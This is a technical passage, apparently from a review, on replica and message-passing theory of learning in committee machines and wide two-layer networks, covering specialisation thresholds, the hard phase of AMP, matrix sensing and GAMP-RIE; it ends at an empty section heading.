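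The two-unit parity machine, y = sign(h₁h₂), shows how to find such a ratio. Flipping the sign of both weight vectors leaves every label unchanged, so E[h | y] = 0 and zero overlap is a fixed point. Near it, g ≈ Mω, where M = E[hhᵀ | y] − I. The diagonal of M is zero, and its off-diagonal entries are 2y/π because the mean of |h₁| is √(2/π). One iteration therefore multiplies a small overlap by α₁ · 4/π², and the overlap grows only if α₁ exceeds π²/4 ≈ 2.47. Troiani and colleagues report this threshold, and their AMP runs at d = 500, averaged over 72 repetitions, follow the state-evolution curve. With three or more units in the product, M vanishes, and AMP learns nothing when the number of examples is proportional to d, however large the ratio.

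### Two hidden units

In a committee machine with two sign units the vote can tie, and Aubin and colleagues set the label to 0 when it does. Half of all labels are then 0. They define the generalisation error as half the mean squared error, so a student without data has an error of 0.25.

| Teacher weights | Event | α₁ = n/d |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | the optimal student and AMP both specialise | 2.04 |
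| binary (±1) | perfect generalisation becomes possible | 1.54 |
| binary (±1) | AMP specialises | 1.58 |
| binary (±1) | AMP generalises perfectly | 1.99 |

With Gaussian weights, both student units learn the same vector below α₁ ≈ 2.04, because there are too few examples to distinguish the two teacher vectors. Above 2.04 the two estimates separate continuously, which is called specialisation, and the error falls quickly. AMP is optimal on both sides of the transition. Specialisation needs a non-linear activation, because the output of a network of linear units depends only on the sum of its weight vectors.

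With binary weights, the student can recover the teacher exactly, and the best possible error jumps to zero at α₁ = 1.54. The teacher has 2d unknown signs, and each label carries at most 1.5 bits because it is 0 with probability 1/2 and +1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. No method could therefore succeed with fewer than 1.33d examples, which is consistent with the threshold of 1.54. AMP begins to specialise gradually at α₁ = 1.58, but its error jumps to zero only at 1.99. Between 1.54 and 1.99, the data practically determine all the weights, yet AMP does not find them. For example, with d = 10,000 and α₁ = 1.7, AMP has 17,000 examples for 20,000 unknown signs and still makes mistakes.

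Aubin and colleagues tested these curves by running AMP with k = 2 and d = 10,000 on ten random problem instances per point. Every run from a random start converged, and the errors and overlaps agreed closely with state evolution for both kinds of weights. The runs test the thresholds 2.04, 1.58 and 1.99. They cannot test 1.54 because it depends on the global maximum of the formula, and no run reaches the better solution at that ratio.

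### Many hidden units

Aubin and colleagues avoid the k-dimensional integrals by letting k grow after d, so that k is large but k/d vanishes. They keep Gaussian weights and the two-number form of the overlap matrix, where q_d measures specialisation and q_a the overlap that all pairs of units share. This part of their work is a prediction based on that symmetric form and an expansion in 1/k.

Before its final sign, the committee's output is the scaled vote (1/√k) Σᵢ sign(hᵢ). On a new input, the votes of the teacher and of a sampled student become jointly Gaussian with correlation

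γ = (2/π)(q_a + arcsin q_d),

so the sampled student gives the wrong label with probability arccos(γ)/π. Aubin and colleagues report this same number as the Bayes-optimal error, since it equals half the mean squared error of the posterior average. A student that outputs the more probable label makes fewer mistakes, with probability arccos(√γ)/π.

When n is much smaller than kd, the optimal student has q_d = 0. As n/d increases, it learns the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, and q_a rises from 0 towards 1. When it has learned the sum exactly, q_a = 1 and γ = 2/π, which gives an error of arccos(2/π)/π ≈ 0.28. The linear part of the sign function accounts for a fraction 2/π of its variance. The remaining 36% depends on the individual weight vectors and acts as noise for an unspecialised student.

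This plateau ends when the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights. Write α̃ = n/(kd). In this regime q_a = 1 − q_d, and q_d solves

q_d = 2α̃ (1 − q_d) (1/√(1 − q_d²) − 1) (2/π) I′(γ).

Here I(γ) = 2E[H(xs) ln H(xs)], with x a standard Gaussian number, s = √(γ/(1 − γ)) and H(u) the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds u. The unspecialised solution, q_d = 0, exists at every α̃. A specialised solution appears at α̃ ≈ 7.17, but its free entropy is lower than that of the unspecialised solution until α̃ ≈ 7.65, where the optimal error jumps. Solving the equation numerically gives the following values.

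| n/(kd) | q_d | Mistakes of one sampled student | Mistakes of the most probable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| any fixed value below 7.65 | 0 | 28.0% | 20.6% |
| just above 7.65 | 0.93 | 20.0% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 0.988 | 13.7% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 6.4% | 4.5% |

For large α̃ the error of the sampled student decays as 1.25/α̃, as Schwarze and Hertz had found for the tree-structured machine. The constant can be derived in terms of the small quantity e = √(2(1 − q_d)). Then 1 − γ ≈ 2e/π, and the equation for q_d reduces to √e = π/(cα̃), where c = −∫ H(u) ln H(u) du ≈ 0.903. The error is about √(2(1 − γ))/π, which equals 2/(√π cα̃) ≈ 1.25/α̃. At α̃ = 20 this gives 6.25%, close to the value in the table.

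AMP stays on the plateau instead of following this curve. For small q_d, the right-hand side of the equation is of order q_d², so each iteration pushes q_d back towards zero, whatever α̃ is. At 20 examples per weight, a student at AMP's fixed point mislabels 28% of new inputs, compared with 6.4% for one from the true posterior. Aubin and colleagues use the expansion to show that the unspecialised solution remains stable as long as n is much smaller than k²d. With 100 hidden units, the optimal student specialises at about 765d examples, while AMP needs at least on the order of 10,000d. They did not calculate the next term in 1/k, which would show whether AMP escapes the plateau at that order.

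### How the gap depends on the activation function

The soft committee machine, which outputs the average or sum of smooth hidden units without a final sign function, behaves similarly in some cases. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* finds that specialisation is gradual for two hidden units and sudden for three or more. For large k, the unspecialised state persists until the number of examples reaches 4πk²d/β, where β is the inverse training temperature. However, *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) reports that specialisation is continuous with ReLU units.

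In *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) explain part of this variation. Their teacher outputs (1/√k) Σᵢ σ(hᵢ) plus Gaussian noise, and k again grows after d. They define the noise sensitivity exponent of σ as the smallest whole number b for which E[σ(z)ᵇ(z² − 1)] is not zero, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The exponent is 1 exactly when the second Hermite coefficient μ₂ of σ is non-zero.

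The reasoning is clearest for even activations, with σ(−z) = σ(z). From the point of view of one hidden unit, the other k − 1 units add up to Gaussian noise, so the unit faces a one-unit problem in which the signal has a strength of only 1/k. For a single unit with an even activation, AMP needs n/d to exceed a critical value α_c given by

1/α_c = E_y (E[z² − 1 | y])².

Expanding this expression for a weak signal gives 1/α_c ~ (1/k)ᵇ, where b is the exponent, so AMP needs about kᵇd examples. Defilippis and colleagues prove this scaling for even activations. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, b = 2, so AMP needs about k²d examples, although about kd are enough in principle.

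Defilippis and colleagues' result for activations that are not even is a prediction, since it relies on the symmetric form of the overlap matrix and on an expansion for large k. If the exponent is 1, AMP specialises at n ~ kd. This includes ReLU, whose μ₂ is not zero, so its gap between AMP and the optimal student can be at most a constant factor. If the exponent is larger than 1, AMP stays unspecialised at least as long as n/d is much smaller than k^{3/2}, while the optimal student specialises once n/d is about k. The sign function is one of these hard cases, because its odd powers average to zero by symmetry and its even powers are constant, so no b satisfies the definition. Defilippis and colleagues regard their result as confirming the gap that Aubin and colleagues predicted in 2018. They consider the bound k^{3/2} too low and leave the true scale open.

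### Is the hard phase hard for every algorithm?

Physicists call a range of sample sizes a hard phase if a low error is possible in principle but no known efficient algorithm reaches it. For the committee machine with two binary units, the hard phase runs from 1.54 to 1.99. For many sign units and Gaussian weights, it starts at n/(kd) ≈ 7.65 and extends at least to n of order k²d.

AMP stops short in this range because of the shape of the free entropy. *Statistical physics and approximate message-passing algorithms for sparse linear estimation problems* (2015) describes message passing as a climb up the free entropy that starts at high error. The climb ends at the first local maximum it reaches, even when a higher one exists at lower error. Just outside the hard phase, the local maximum has disappeared but a nearly flat stretch remains, so AMP needs more iterations the closer the sample size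 is to the boundary. *Glassy nature of the hard phase in inference problems* (2018) found that the region where AMP gets stuck contains exponentially many local optima, all with a higher free energy (a lower free entropy) than the true posterior.

None of this rules out a better algorithm of a different kind. Aubin and colleagues call it a conjecture that AMP is the best polynomial-time algorithm for these models. The strongest support for it is a theorem that AMP with the Bayes-optimal update functions has the lowest error among first-order methods, a narrower class that uses the data only through multiplications by the input matrix and its transpose. Gradient descent on the whole data set belongs to this class, so it cannot beat AMP after the same number of steps.

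The theorem for one unit also limits how well networks can be learned. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) considers a teacher whose output is a sum of separate units, and an algorithm that is given all but one of them. Subtracting the known units from the labels leaves a one-unit problem, for which AMP is the best first-order method. AMP cannot do better on that unit when it has to learn all the units at once.

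Aubin and colleagues conjecture that a student with extra hidden units would not avoid the hard phase or improve on AMP's error in their model, but they did not test this.

The broader belief that a hard phase stops every polynomial-time algorithm has counterexamples, and *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) discusses two. The first is planted XOR-SAT, a system of equations in true/false variables with a hidden solution. It has a hard phase, but Gaussian elimination solves it because the equations are linear. The second is noiseless phase retrieval, a teacher–student problem with one hidden unit, where the student sees only the absolute value of a linear unit's output. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice, solves it in polynomial time at the smallest sample size for which a solution is possible.

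Both methods, LLL and Gaussian elimination, break down under even a small amount of noise, according to *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021). The same paper notes that a slightly noisy version of one of the problems it solves is provably hard under a standard assumption of lattice-based cryptography. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) states that the corresponding conjecture for low-degree algorithms, a broad class that computes simple polynomials of the data, covers only problems with at least a constant amount of noise per input.

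The conjecture in this restricted form does not apply to the committee machine with two binary units, because that model has no label noise. Lattice methods do not apply directly either, because they use the exact digits of real-valued observations and a committee's label takes only three values. The gap for many units is better supported, because Defilippis and colleagues find it in a model with noisy labels.

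## Replica calculations for wide networks that reduce to a simpler problem

When k is proportional to d, the k × k overlap matrix in the replica formula grows with the network. In two cases the calculation still reduces to a few numbers, because the labels depend on the kd weights only through a simpler object. This object is a vector with d entries when there are n ~ d examples, and a symmetric d × d matrix when the activation is quadratic and there are n ~ d² examples. One overlap for each pair of networks is then enough.

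### With n ~ d, the non-linear part acts as noise

Cui and colleagues consider a teacher with Gaussian weights, k = γd hidden units, readout weights with mean zero and variance one, and an activation with mean zero under Gaussian input. Their student must also learn the readout weights.

After the average over inputs, the replica calculation needs the joint distribution of the outputs λᵃ and λᵇ of two networks a and b on the same input. For weight vectors of length √d, the Hermite expansion gives their covariance:

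E λᵃλᵇ = (1/k) Σ_{i,l} vᵢᵃ v_lᵇ Σ_{m≥1} (μ_m²/m!) (wᵢᵃ · w_lᵇ / d)^m.

The linear term, m = 1, simplifies to μ₁² uᵃ · uᵇ/d, where u = (1/√k) Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ is a vector with d entries. The kd weights enter this term only through u.

The terms with m ≥ 2 contain powers of the overlaps between individual hidden units. Within one network, each unit has overlap 1 with itself, and these self-overlaps add up to the variance of the non-linear part of the activation, ν = E σ(z)² − μ₁². Between two different networks, the overlaps are of order 1/√d if no unit of one is aligned with a unit of the other. Their squares are of order 1/d, and the random signs of the readout weights make the k² contributions cancel, so the terms with m ≥ 2 between the networks vanish as d grows.

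This argument rests on two conjectures. The first is that the outputs of the teacher and of several sampled students are jointly Gaussian on a new input. Earlier theorems establish this kind of property for a single network with independent random weights, and they carry over to a sampled student because, by the Nishimori identity, its weights have the same distribution as the teacher's. The second is that students do not specialise. Cui and colleagues infer this from the committee machine, where specialisation requires n/d to be at least of order k, whereas here n/d stays fixed while k grows. They name the lack of a proof that students do not specialise as the main obstacle to proving the full result, because if student units were correlated with teacher units, the non-linear parts of the two networks would be correlated too. Proofs of the equivalence exist for some ranges of width and sample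 size.

Under the two conjectures, the data look like the output of one linear unit with extra label noise:

y = μ₁ u⁰ · x/√d + √(ν + Δ) ξ, with ξ a standard Gaussian number.

The non-linear part is not really random, since the same input always produces the same value. It acts as noise because order d examples reveal almost nothing about it. Dividing the labels by μ₁ gives the linear unit already solved with the replica formula, with noise variance Δ_eff = (ν + Δ)/μ₁². The optimal error above the label noise is therefore

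**ν + μ₁² E, where E² + (α₁ + Δ_eff − 1) E − Δ_eff = 0.**

E is the relative error on the linear part, which equals 1 without data. The width ratio γ does not appear in the formula.

### A centred ReLU network

For the centred ReLU, μ₁ = ½ and ν ≈ 0.0908. With label noise Δ = 0.1, the effective noise is Δ_eff = 0.1908/0.25 ≈ 0.763. At α₁ = 2 the equation becomes

E² + 1.763 E − 0.763 = 0,

so E ≈ 0.360. The error above the label noise is 0.0908 + 0.25 × 0.360 ≈ 0.181, and the full test error is 0.281. The same equation gives the rest of the learning curve:

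| α₁ = n/d | Relative error E on the linear part | Optimal error above label noise | Test error with label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.341 | 0.441 |
| 0.5 | 0.752 | 0.279 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.334 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.181 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.155 | 0.130 | 0.230 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.110 | 0.210 |
| large, but fixed as d grows | 0 | 0.091 | 0.191 |

At α₁ = 2, the non-linear part accounts for half of the error above the noise. Five times as much data reduces the total error above the noise from 0.181 to 0.110, but it does not fall below 0.091 at any fixed n/d.

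Classification error has a similar floor. If the label is the sign of the centred ReLU teacher's output, without noise, a student that has perfectly learned only the linear part predicts the wrong sign with probability arccos(√(0.25/0.341))/π, about 17%.

### Ridge regression reaches the optimal error

Ridge regression is optimal for a linear unit with Gaussian weights, so it should also be optimal here. It chooses the vector w that minimises

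½ Σ_μ (y_μ − w · x_μ/√d)² + (c/2) ‖w‖².

Cui and colleagues find that the best penalty is c = (ν + Δ)/μ₁², the noise-to-signal ratio of the equivalent model, and that it achieves the Bayes-optimal error. For the ReLU example, this gives c = 0.763 and an error of 0.181 at α₁ = 2. The error rises to 0.188 with c = 0.4, which accounts only for the label noise, and to 0.282 with no penalty.

Kernel regression is also optimal when its penalty is well tuned. It is equivalent to ridge regression on infinitely many random hidden units. If these units have the same activation as the teacher, the best penalty is Δ, because the kernel's non-linear part provides the rest of the regularisation. A kernel that is more non-linear than the teacher provides too much regularisation, so its best penalty can be negative. For a teacher with activation tanh(2x) and a kernel built from random sign units, the best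 penalty is about −0.24. If the number of random units is instead a fixed multiple of d, the error stays above the optimal error even with the best penalty.

Cui and colleagues tested the prediction for the centred ReLU by sampling the posterior with a Gibbs sampler, which redraws groups of variables in turn from their conditional distributions. With d = k = 1,000 and 20 random teachers, the measured errors agreed well with the formula. They also trained a network with 1,500 hidden units by gradient descent on data from a tanh(2x) teacher (d = 500, k = 700), and it did not beat ridge regression.

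The conclusion does not extend to larger samples. With d = 30 and k = 20, Cui and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the order of d² examples from a ReLU teacher, and the network's error fell to about 10⁻⁵. Kernel regression on the same data had an error about a thousand times larger because it learned only a quadratic approximation of the teacher.

### Quadratic activation: each label is a linear measurement of a matrix

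Maillard and colleagues derive the optimal error at n ~ d² for σ(x) = x². The teacher's label is

y = (1/k) Σᵢ (w⁰ᵢ · x/√d + √Δ zᵢ)²,

with Gaussian weights, all readout weights equal to one, and a separate noise term zᵢ in each unit. Without noise, expanding the squares gives

y = xᵀS⁰x/d, where S⁰ = (1/k) Σᵢ w⁰ᵢ w⁰ᵢᵀ.

The label is quadratic in the input but linear in the entries of the symmetric matrix S⁰. With noise, subtracting the mean and multiplying by √d gives, to leading order,

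√d (y − 1 − Δ) ≈ Tr(Z S⁰) + √Δ_S ξ, where Z = (xxᵀ − I)/√d and Δ_S = 2Δ(2 + Δ)/γ.

Learning the network is therefore an instance of *matrix sensing*: recovering an unknown matrix from noisy linear measurements. The optimal student needs only the posterior mean Ŝ of the matrix. The rescaled error ε, which equals 1 without data, is

ε = (γ/d) E Σ_{i,j} (S⁰ᵢⱼ − Ŝᵢⱼ)².

If the network's output carried the factor 1/√k instead of 1/k, the squared error above the noise would be 2ε.

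The replica calculation requires the joint distribution of Tr(ZSᵃ) for several networks on one example. Each trace is a sum of many small terms, so for large d the traces are jointly Gaussian, with covariances 2 Tr(SᵃSᵇ)/d. Each pair of networks is then described by one number, q = Tr(SᵃSᵇ)/d, instead of a k × k overlap matrix. Without data, q is 1, and when the student recovers S⁰ exactly, q is 1 + 1/γ.

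### Matrix denoising

The rest of the calculation follows the one for few hidden units, with replica symmetry assumed again, except for the problem that involves the weights. Previously the weights separated into d independent groups, and each group was a small estimation problem. The entries of S⁰ do not separate in this way, because they all come from the same k weight vectors. The student therefore has to estimate the whole matrix from a noisy copy,

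Y = S⁰ + √τ G,

where G is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with off-diagonal variance 1/d. This problem is called *matrix denoising*. The variance τ is the inverse of the signal strength r in the formula for few hidden units, and it measures how much the n examples jointly reveal about S⁰.

Matrix denoising has an exact solution because rotating S⁰ does not change its probability. The prior therefore gives no information about the eigenvectors, and only the eigenvalues enter the formula. For large d, the eigenvalues of S⁰ follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution ρ₀. If γ < 1, a fraction 1 − γ of them are zero and the others lie between (1 − 1/√γ)² and (1 + 1/√γ)². For γ = ½, this interval is 0.17 to 5.83. The eigenvalues of √τ G alone follow a semicircle distribution between −2√τ and 2√τ.

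The eigenvalue distribution ρ_τ of the sum Y is the *free convolution* of ρ₀ with this semicircle. Free convolution is the large-matrix analogue of ordinary convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent numbers. The eigenvectors of signal and noise point in unrelated directions, so ρ₀ and τ determine ρ_τ.

The last ingredient is the *logarithmic energy*,

Λ(ρ) = ∫∫ ρ(a) ρ(b) ln|a − b| da db,

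the average logarithm of the distance between two eigenvalues. It enters the formula as a measure of volume. The set of symmetric matrices with given eigenvalues has a volume proportional to the product of all the distances between them, whose logarithm is about (d²/2) Λ. The eigenvalues of Y are nearly deterministic and its eigenvectors are uniformly random, so the entropy of Y is the logarithm of this volume. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives the information that Y carries about S⁰, in nats divided by d²:

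I(τ) = ½ Λ(ρ_τ) − ¼ ln τ + ⅛.

### The formula for the optimal error

With these definitions, and with Z(D) computed for the rescaled labels, the replica-symmetric free entropy is

**lim E ln Z(D)/d² = sup_q inf_τ { (1 + 1/γ − q)/(4τ) − I(τ) − (α₂/2) ln[2πe(Δ_S + 2(1 + 1/γ − q))] }.**

The last term comes from the labels, and the other two come from the denoising problem. Setting the derivatives to zero leaves one equation for τ, and τ gives the error:

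(4π²/3) τ ∫ρ_τ(a)³ da = 1 − 2α₂ + Δ_S/(2τ), ε = 2γα₂τ − γΔ_S/2.

Xu, Maillard and colleagues have since proved the formula when γ ≠ 1 and the labels have a little extra noise (*Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, 2025).

Very large γ is one of the two limits that give explicit curves. In this limit, S⁰ − I is a small matrix with nearly independent Gaussian entries, and learning it is a linear regression with about d²/2 unknowns. The error then satisfies the same quadratic equation as for the linear unit, with α₁ replaced by 2α₂ and Δ by Δ(2 + Δ). Without noise, ε = 1 − 2α₂ for α₂ ≤ ½.

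When γ is very small, the natural variable is the number of examples per weight, a = n/(kd). Without noise, ε stays at 1 until a = ½, so the optimal student learns nothing useful until it has one example for every two weights. Beyond that point, ε follows 4a(1 − a) and reaches zero at a = 1. Maillard and colleagues obtain the same curve from the formula for a fixed number of hidden units by letting d grow first and then k. This agreement is a useful check because the two calculations treat the weights quite differently.

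### How many examples determine the network

Without label noise, the error falls continuously from 1 and reaches exactly zero at a threshold, which follows from the formula in a few lines. Zero error corresponds to τ → 0, where the right-hand side of the equation for τ tends to 1 − 2α₂. The integral on the left-hand side behaves differently for narrow and wide networks.

- If γ < 1, a fraction 1 − γ of the eigenvalues of S⁰ are zero, and weak noise spreads them into a narrow semicircle with total mass 1 − γ and variance (1 − γ)τ. For a semicircle with mass 1 and variance s, the integral of the cubed density is 3/(4π²s). The left-hand side therefore tends to (1 − γ)³/(1 − γ) = (1 − γ)², and the threshold is α₂ = γ − γ²/2.
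- If γ > 1, there are no zero eigenvalues, the left-hand side tends to zero, and the threshold is α₂ = ½.

Counting unknowns leads to the same numbers. The teacher has kd weights, but multiplying the k × d weight matrix by any k × k rotation leaves S⁰ unchanged. Such a rotation has k(k − 1)/2 free parameters. For k ≤ d this leaves kd − k(k − 1)/2 unknowns, or (γ − γ²/2)d² to leading order. For k ≥ d, S⁰ is a general symmetric matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which is about d²/2. For example, at d = 150:

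| k | γ | Weights | Threshold α₂ | Examples needed | Examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1 | 2,250 | 0.095 | about 2,140 | 0.95 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 11,250 | 0.375 | about 8,440 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 1 | 22,500 | 0.5 | 11,250 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 2 | 45,000 | 0.5 | 11,250 | 0.25 |

The agreement with the count was not guaranteed, since the optimal student for binary committee machines, for example, needs more examples than a simple information count suggests. The slope of the error curve at the threshold is −2 − 4/γ + 12/(1 + γ) for γ ≤ 1 and −2 + 2/γ for γ ≥ 1. It equals −2 at γ = ½ and zero at γ = 1, where the error curve flattens as the error approaches zero. With label noise there is no threshold, and the error decreases smoothly towards zero as α₂ grows.

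Maillard and colleagues also extend the formula to random readout weights that the student has to learn. The matrix becomes S⁰ = (1/k) Σᵢ vᵢ w⁰ᵢw⁰ᵢᵀ, and the formula changes only in the eigenvalue distribution ρ₀ and, slightly, in the noise variance.

### GAMP-RIE, an algorithm that reaches the optimal error

The formula gives the lowest possible error without showing how to reach it. For this purpose Maillard and colleagues combine approximate message passing for noisy linear measurements with the optimal matrix denoiser, which belongs to the class of *rotationally invariant estimators*. They call the result GAMP-RIE. It stores an estimate Ŝ of the matrix and no estimate of the individual weights. Each iteration has four steps:

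1. Predict each rescaled label: ω_μ = Tr(Z_μŜ) − V g_μ, with g_μ from the previous iteration and V the expected variance of the prediction.
2. Compare the prediction with the rescaled label ỹ_μ: g_μ = (ỹ_μ − ω_μ)/(Δ_S + V).
3. Add the evidence from all examples to the current estimate: R = Ŝ + 2τ Σ_μ g_μZ_μ/d, with 1/τ = 4α₂ times the average of g_μ². For large d, R behaves like S⁰ plus Gaussian noise of variance τ.
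4. Denoise R to obtain the new Ŝ, and set V to twice the expected denoising error.

The denoiser in step 4 keeps the eigenvectors of R and replaces each eigenvalue a with a − 2τh(a), where

h(a) = ∫ρ_τ(b)/(a − b) db,

with the singularity at b = a treated symmetrically. Noise pushes neighbouring eigenvalues apart, and the correction undoes this effect on average. If S⁰ were zero, R would be pure noise with a semicircle of eigenvalues, for which h(a) = a/(2τ). The rule would then map every eigenvalue to zero, as it should.

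The state evolution of GAMP-RIE has the same fixed points as the replica formula. Maillard and colleagues found only one fixed point at every setting they examined, so the algorithm should reach the optimal error in polynomial time, with no hard phase. With a single quadratic unit, by contrast, noiseless recovery is possible from n = d examples, but AMP needs about 1.13d. The theorem behind state evolution applies when independent Gaussian matrices replace the Z_μ, which are built from the inputs. Maillard and colleagues rely on the conjecture that this replacement does not change the error.

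They tested GAMP-RIE at γ = ½ with d = 100 and d = 200, both without noise and with Δ = 0.0625, averaging eight runs per point. The errors agreed closely with the formula even at these small sizes. Barbier and colleagues later extended the algorithm to other activation functions.

### Why the student cannot recover the weights

Above the threshold the student predicts every noiseless label exactly, but the data give almost no information about the teacher's individual hidden units. The labels depend only on S⁰, and rotating the k weight vectors among themselves leaves S⁰ unchanged. The rotation also leaves the probability of Gaussian weights unchanged, so each rotated network has the same posterior probability as the teacher.

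Suppose that k ≤ d and the student has learned S⁰ exactly. A student sampled from the posterior then has the weight matrix OW⁰, where W⁰ is the teacher's weight matrix and O is a uniformly random k × k rotation or reflection. The student's error is zero, but the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit is approximately one entry of O, whose typical size is 1/√k, or about 0.12 with 75 hidden units. More data cannot increase this overlap, so specialisation never occurs.

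*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* points out that weights of ±1 break the rotational symmetry, because a general rotation turns ±1 entries into other numbers. Maillard and colleagues expected their formula to hold for other weight distributions with the same mean and variance, based on a conjecture about matrix denoising that they describe as debated. This cannot be true for binary weights at every sample size, because the data can carry at most kd ln 2 nats of information about kd random signs, while the information predicted by the Gaussian formula grows without limit as α₂ increases. The optimal error for binary weights must therefore fall below the formula's prediction once α₂ is large enough.

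Barbier and colleagues report that, with Gaussian weights, specialisation requires an activation that also contains Hermite polynomials above degree two. The labels then depend on more than S⁰, and the reduction to matrix sensing is no longer exact.

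## Replica and cavity calculations for wide networks with general activations

ReLU, tanh and most other activations contain Hermite polynomials above degree two, so neither of these two reductions covers them when k ~ d and n ~ d². Jean Barbier, Francesco Camilli, Minh-Toan Nguyen, Mauro Pastore and Rudy Skerk proposed formulas for this case in three papers in 2025, and Nguyen and Barbier obtained part of the same result with a cavity argument in 2026. All these formulas are predictions, and the group's confidence in them changed from one version to the next.

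### The overlaps that survive

As in the calculation for n ~ d, the outputs of the teacher and several sampled students on one new input are assumed to be jointly Gaussian, so only their covariances matter. For two networks a and b that share the teacher's readout weights, the Hermite expansion gives

E λᵃλᵇ = Σ_{ℓ≥1} (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) R_ℓ, with R_ℓ = (1/k) Σ_{i,j} vᵢvⱼ (Ωᵢⱼ)^ℓ and Ωᵢⱼ = wᵢᵃ · wⱼᵇ/d.

The series contains infinitely many overlaps R_ℓ, but most of them reduce to something simpler.

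- **R₁** compares two vectors with d entries. With d² examples the student learns this vector completely, so R₁ = 1.
- **R₂** equals Tr(SᵃSᵇ)/d², where S = (1/√k) Σᵢ vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ is the quadratic combination of the weights. A student can increase R₂ without aligning any of its units with the teacher's.
- **R₃ and higher** need aligned units. Two unaligned units have an overlap of about 1/√d, so all such pairs together contribute at most about k/d^{ℓ/2} to R_ℓ. At d = 150 and k = 75 this is 0.5 for ℓ = 2 but only 0.04 for ℓ = 3, and it vanishes for ℓ ≥ 3 as d grows.

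The group further assumes that each student unit aligns with at most one teacher unit, and that the two have the same readout weight. The units can then be numbered so that partners share an index. Let Q(v) be the overlap between partners whose readout weight is v. For every ℓ ≥ 3, R_ℓ is then the average of v²Q(v)^ℓ over the readout weights. Q is a single number if all readouts are equal, and a function if they follow a continuous distribution.

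The optimal error above the label noise depends only on R₂ and Q:

**ε = (μ₂²/2)(1 + γv̄² − R₂) + g(1) − E_v[v² g(Q(v))], with g(x) = Σ_{ℓ≥3} μ_ℓ² x^ℓ/ℓ!.**

Here v̄ is the mean of the readout weights, whose mean square is one. The remaining task is to find the values of R₂ and Q that dominate the posterior.

### January 2025: two theories side by side

In their January 2025 paper, Barbier and colleagues computed the free entropy f_uni for a student with no aligned units and f_sp for a student whose units have a common overlap Q with their partners. They predicted that the student specialises at the smallest α₂ = n/d² for which f_sp ≥ f_uni.

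The two expressions use different terms for the information the data give about S. In f_uni the term comes from matrix denoising and accounts for all entries of S being built from the same k weight vectors. In f_sp it is ¼ ln[1 + R̂₂(1 − Q²)], where R̂₂ is a signal strength. This is correct for a matrix with independent Gaussian entries, which S resembles only when k is much larger than d. At Q = 0 the specialised theory therefore does not reduce to the unspecialised one, except for very wide networks. It also gives all units the same overlap, whatever their readout weights. Barbier and colleagues call the location of the transition heuristic and intend the whole theory only as an approximation.

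### May 2025: one potential with a matrix integral

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* replaced the two theories with a single function of R₂ and Q. For Gaussian label noise, the free entropy per example is the stationary value of

**−½ ln[2πe(Δ + ε)] + (1/α₂) { ¼R̂₂(1 + γv̄² − R₂) + γ E_v[ψ(Q̂(v)) − ½Q(v)Q̂(v)] − ι(R̂₂ + s) + ι(s) },**

and if there are several stationary points, the highest one counts. The variables R̂₂ and Q̂(v) are the signal strengths conjugate to R₂ and Q(v). The function ψ is the one-weight free entropy from the calculation for few hidden units, and it is the only place where the distribution of the weights enters. The function ι(x) is the information, in nats divided by d², that a noisy copy of S at signal strength x reveals about S.

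The number s links the two kinds of learning. Aligned units give some information about S, and s is the strength of a noisy copy of S that would give the same amount. The error in denoising this copy, normalised to 1 without data, equals 1 − E_v[v²Q(v)²]. The difference ι(R̂₂ + s) − ι(s) is then the information about S that the student gets from the data beyond what the aligned units give.

Deriving this expression by replicas is harder than for narrow networks because one must count the weight configurations with a given R₂. Since S is quadratic in the weights, fixing R₂ constrains products of four weights. The group therefore integrates over the matrices S instead of the weights. The exact distribution of these matrices at given Q is too complicated, so they replace it with the distribution of matrices built from Gaussian weights, with a coupling between replicas tuned to reproduce the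 correct average of Tr(SᵃSᵇ). This leaves the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber (HCIZ) or spherical integral, an average over all rotations O of the exponential of Tr(OAOᵀB), for fixed symmetric matrices A and B. The integral rarely has a usable closed form, but it does in the case that arises here.

The substitution preserves one average but not the full distribution, and the group writes that "we do not expect these formulas to be exact". One test case, σ(x) = x² with Gaussian weights, supports this caution. Xu and colleagues have proved a formula for this case that corresponds to Q = 0, but when γ is below about 1, the numerical maximum of the potential lies at a positive Q. The resulting free entropy is wrong by at most about 1%, and setting Q = 0 by hand restores the proved result. The potential is so flat in Q that numerical error in the matrix terms might explain the discrepancy.

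### October 2025: more layers, and a split verdict on exactness

The October 2025 paper by Barbier and colleagues keeps the formula for one hidden layer. If μ₂ = 0, they conjecture that it is exact, and they give a partial proof for a special activation. If μ₂ ≠ 0, they say they can neither confirm nor rule out that it is exact.

They also extend the method to networks with several hidden layers, all of width proportional to d. Two hidden layers require μ₂ = 0. The student then has an overlap for each layer and a further one for the product of the two weight matrices, which it can partly learn without learning either factor. This product brings back a matrix integral, so the exactness of the formula is again undecided. With three or more hidden layers they also set μ₁ = 0, which removes every matrix integral, and they are confident that this formula is exact. The covariance between the outputs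 of two networks becomes a nested expression,

E_v[v² g(Q_L(v) g(Q_{L−1} g(… g(Q₁)…)))],

where Q₁ to Q_L are the overlaps of the L layers. If one of them is zero, the whole expression is zero, so all layers specialise together at a single transition. The restrictions on the activation keep the number of overlaps manageable and do not reflect a limit of the method.

### The universal phase

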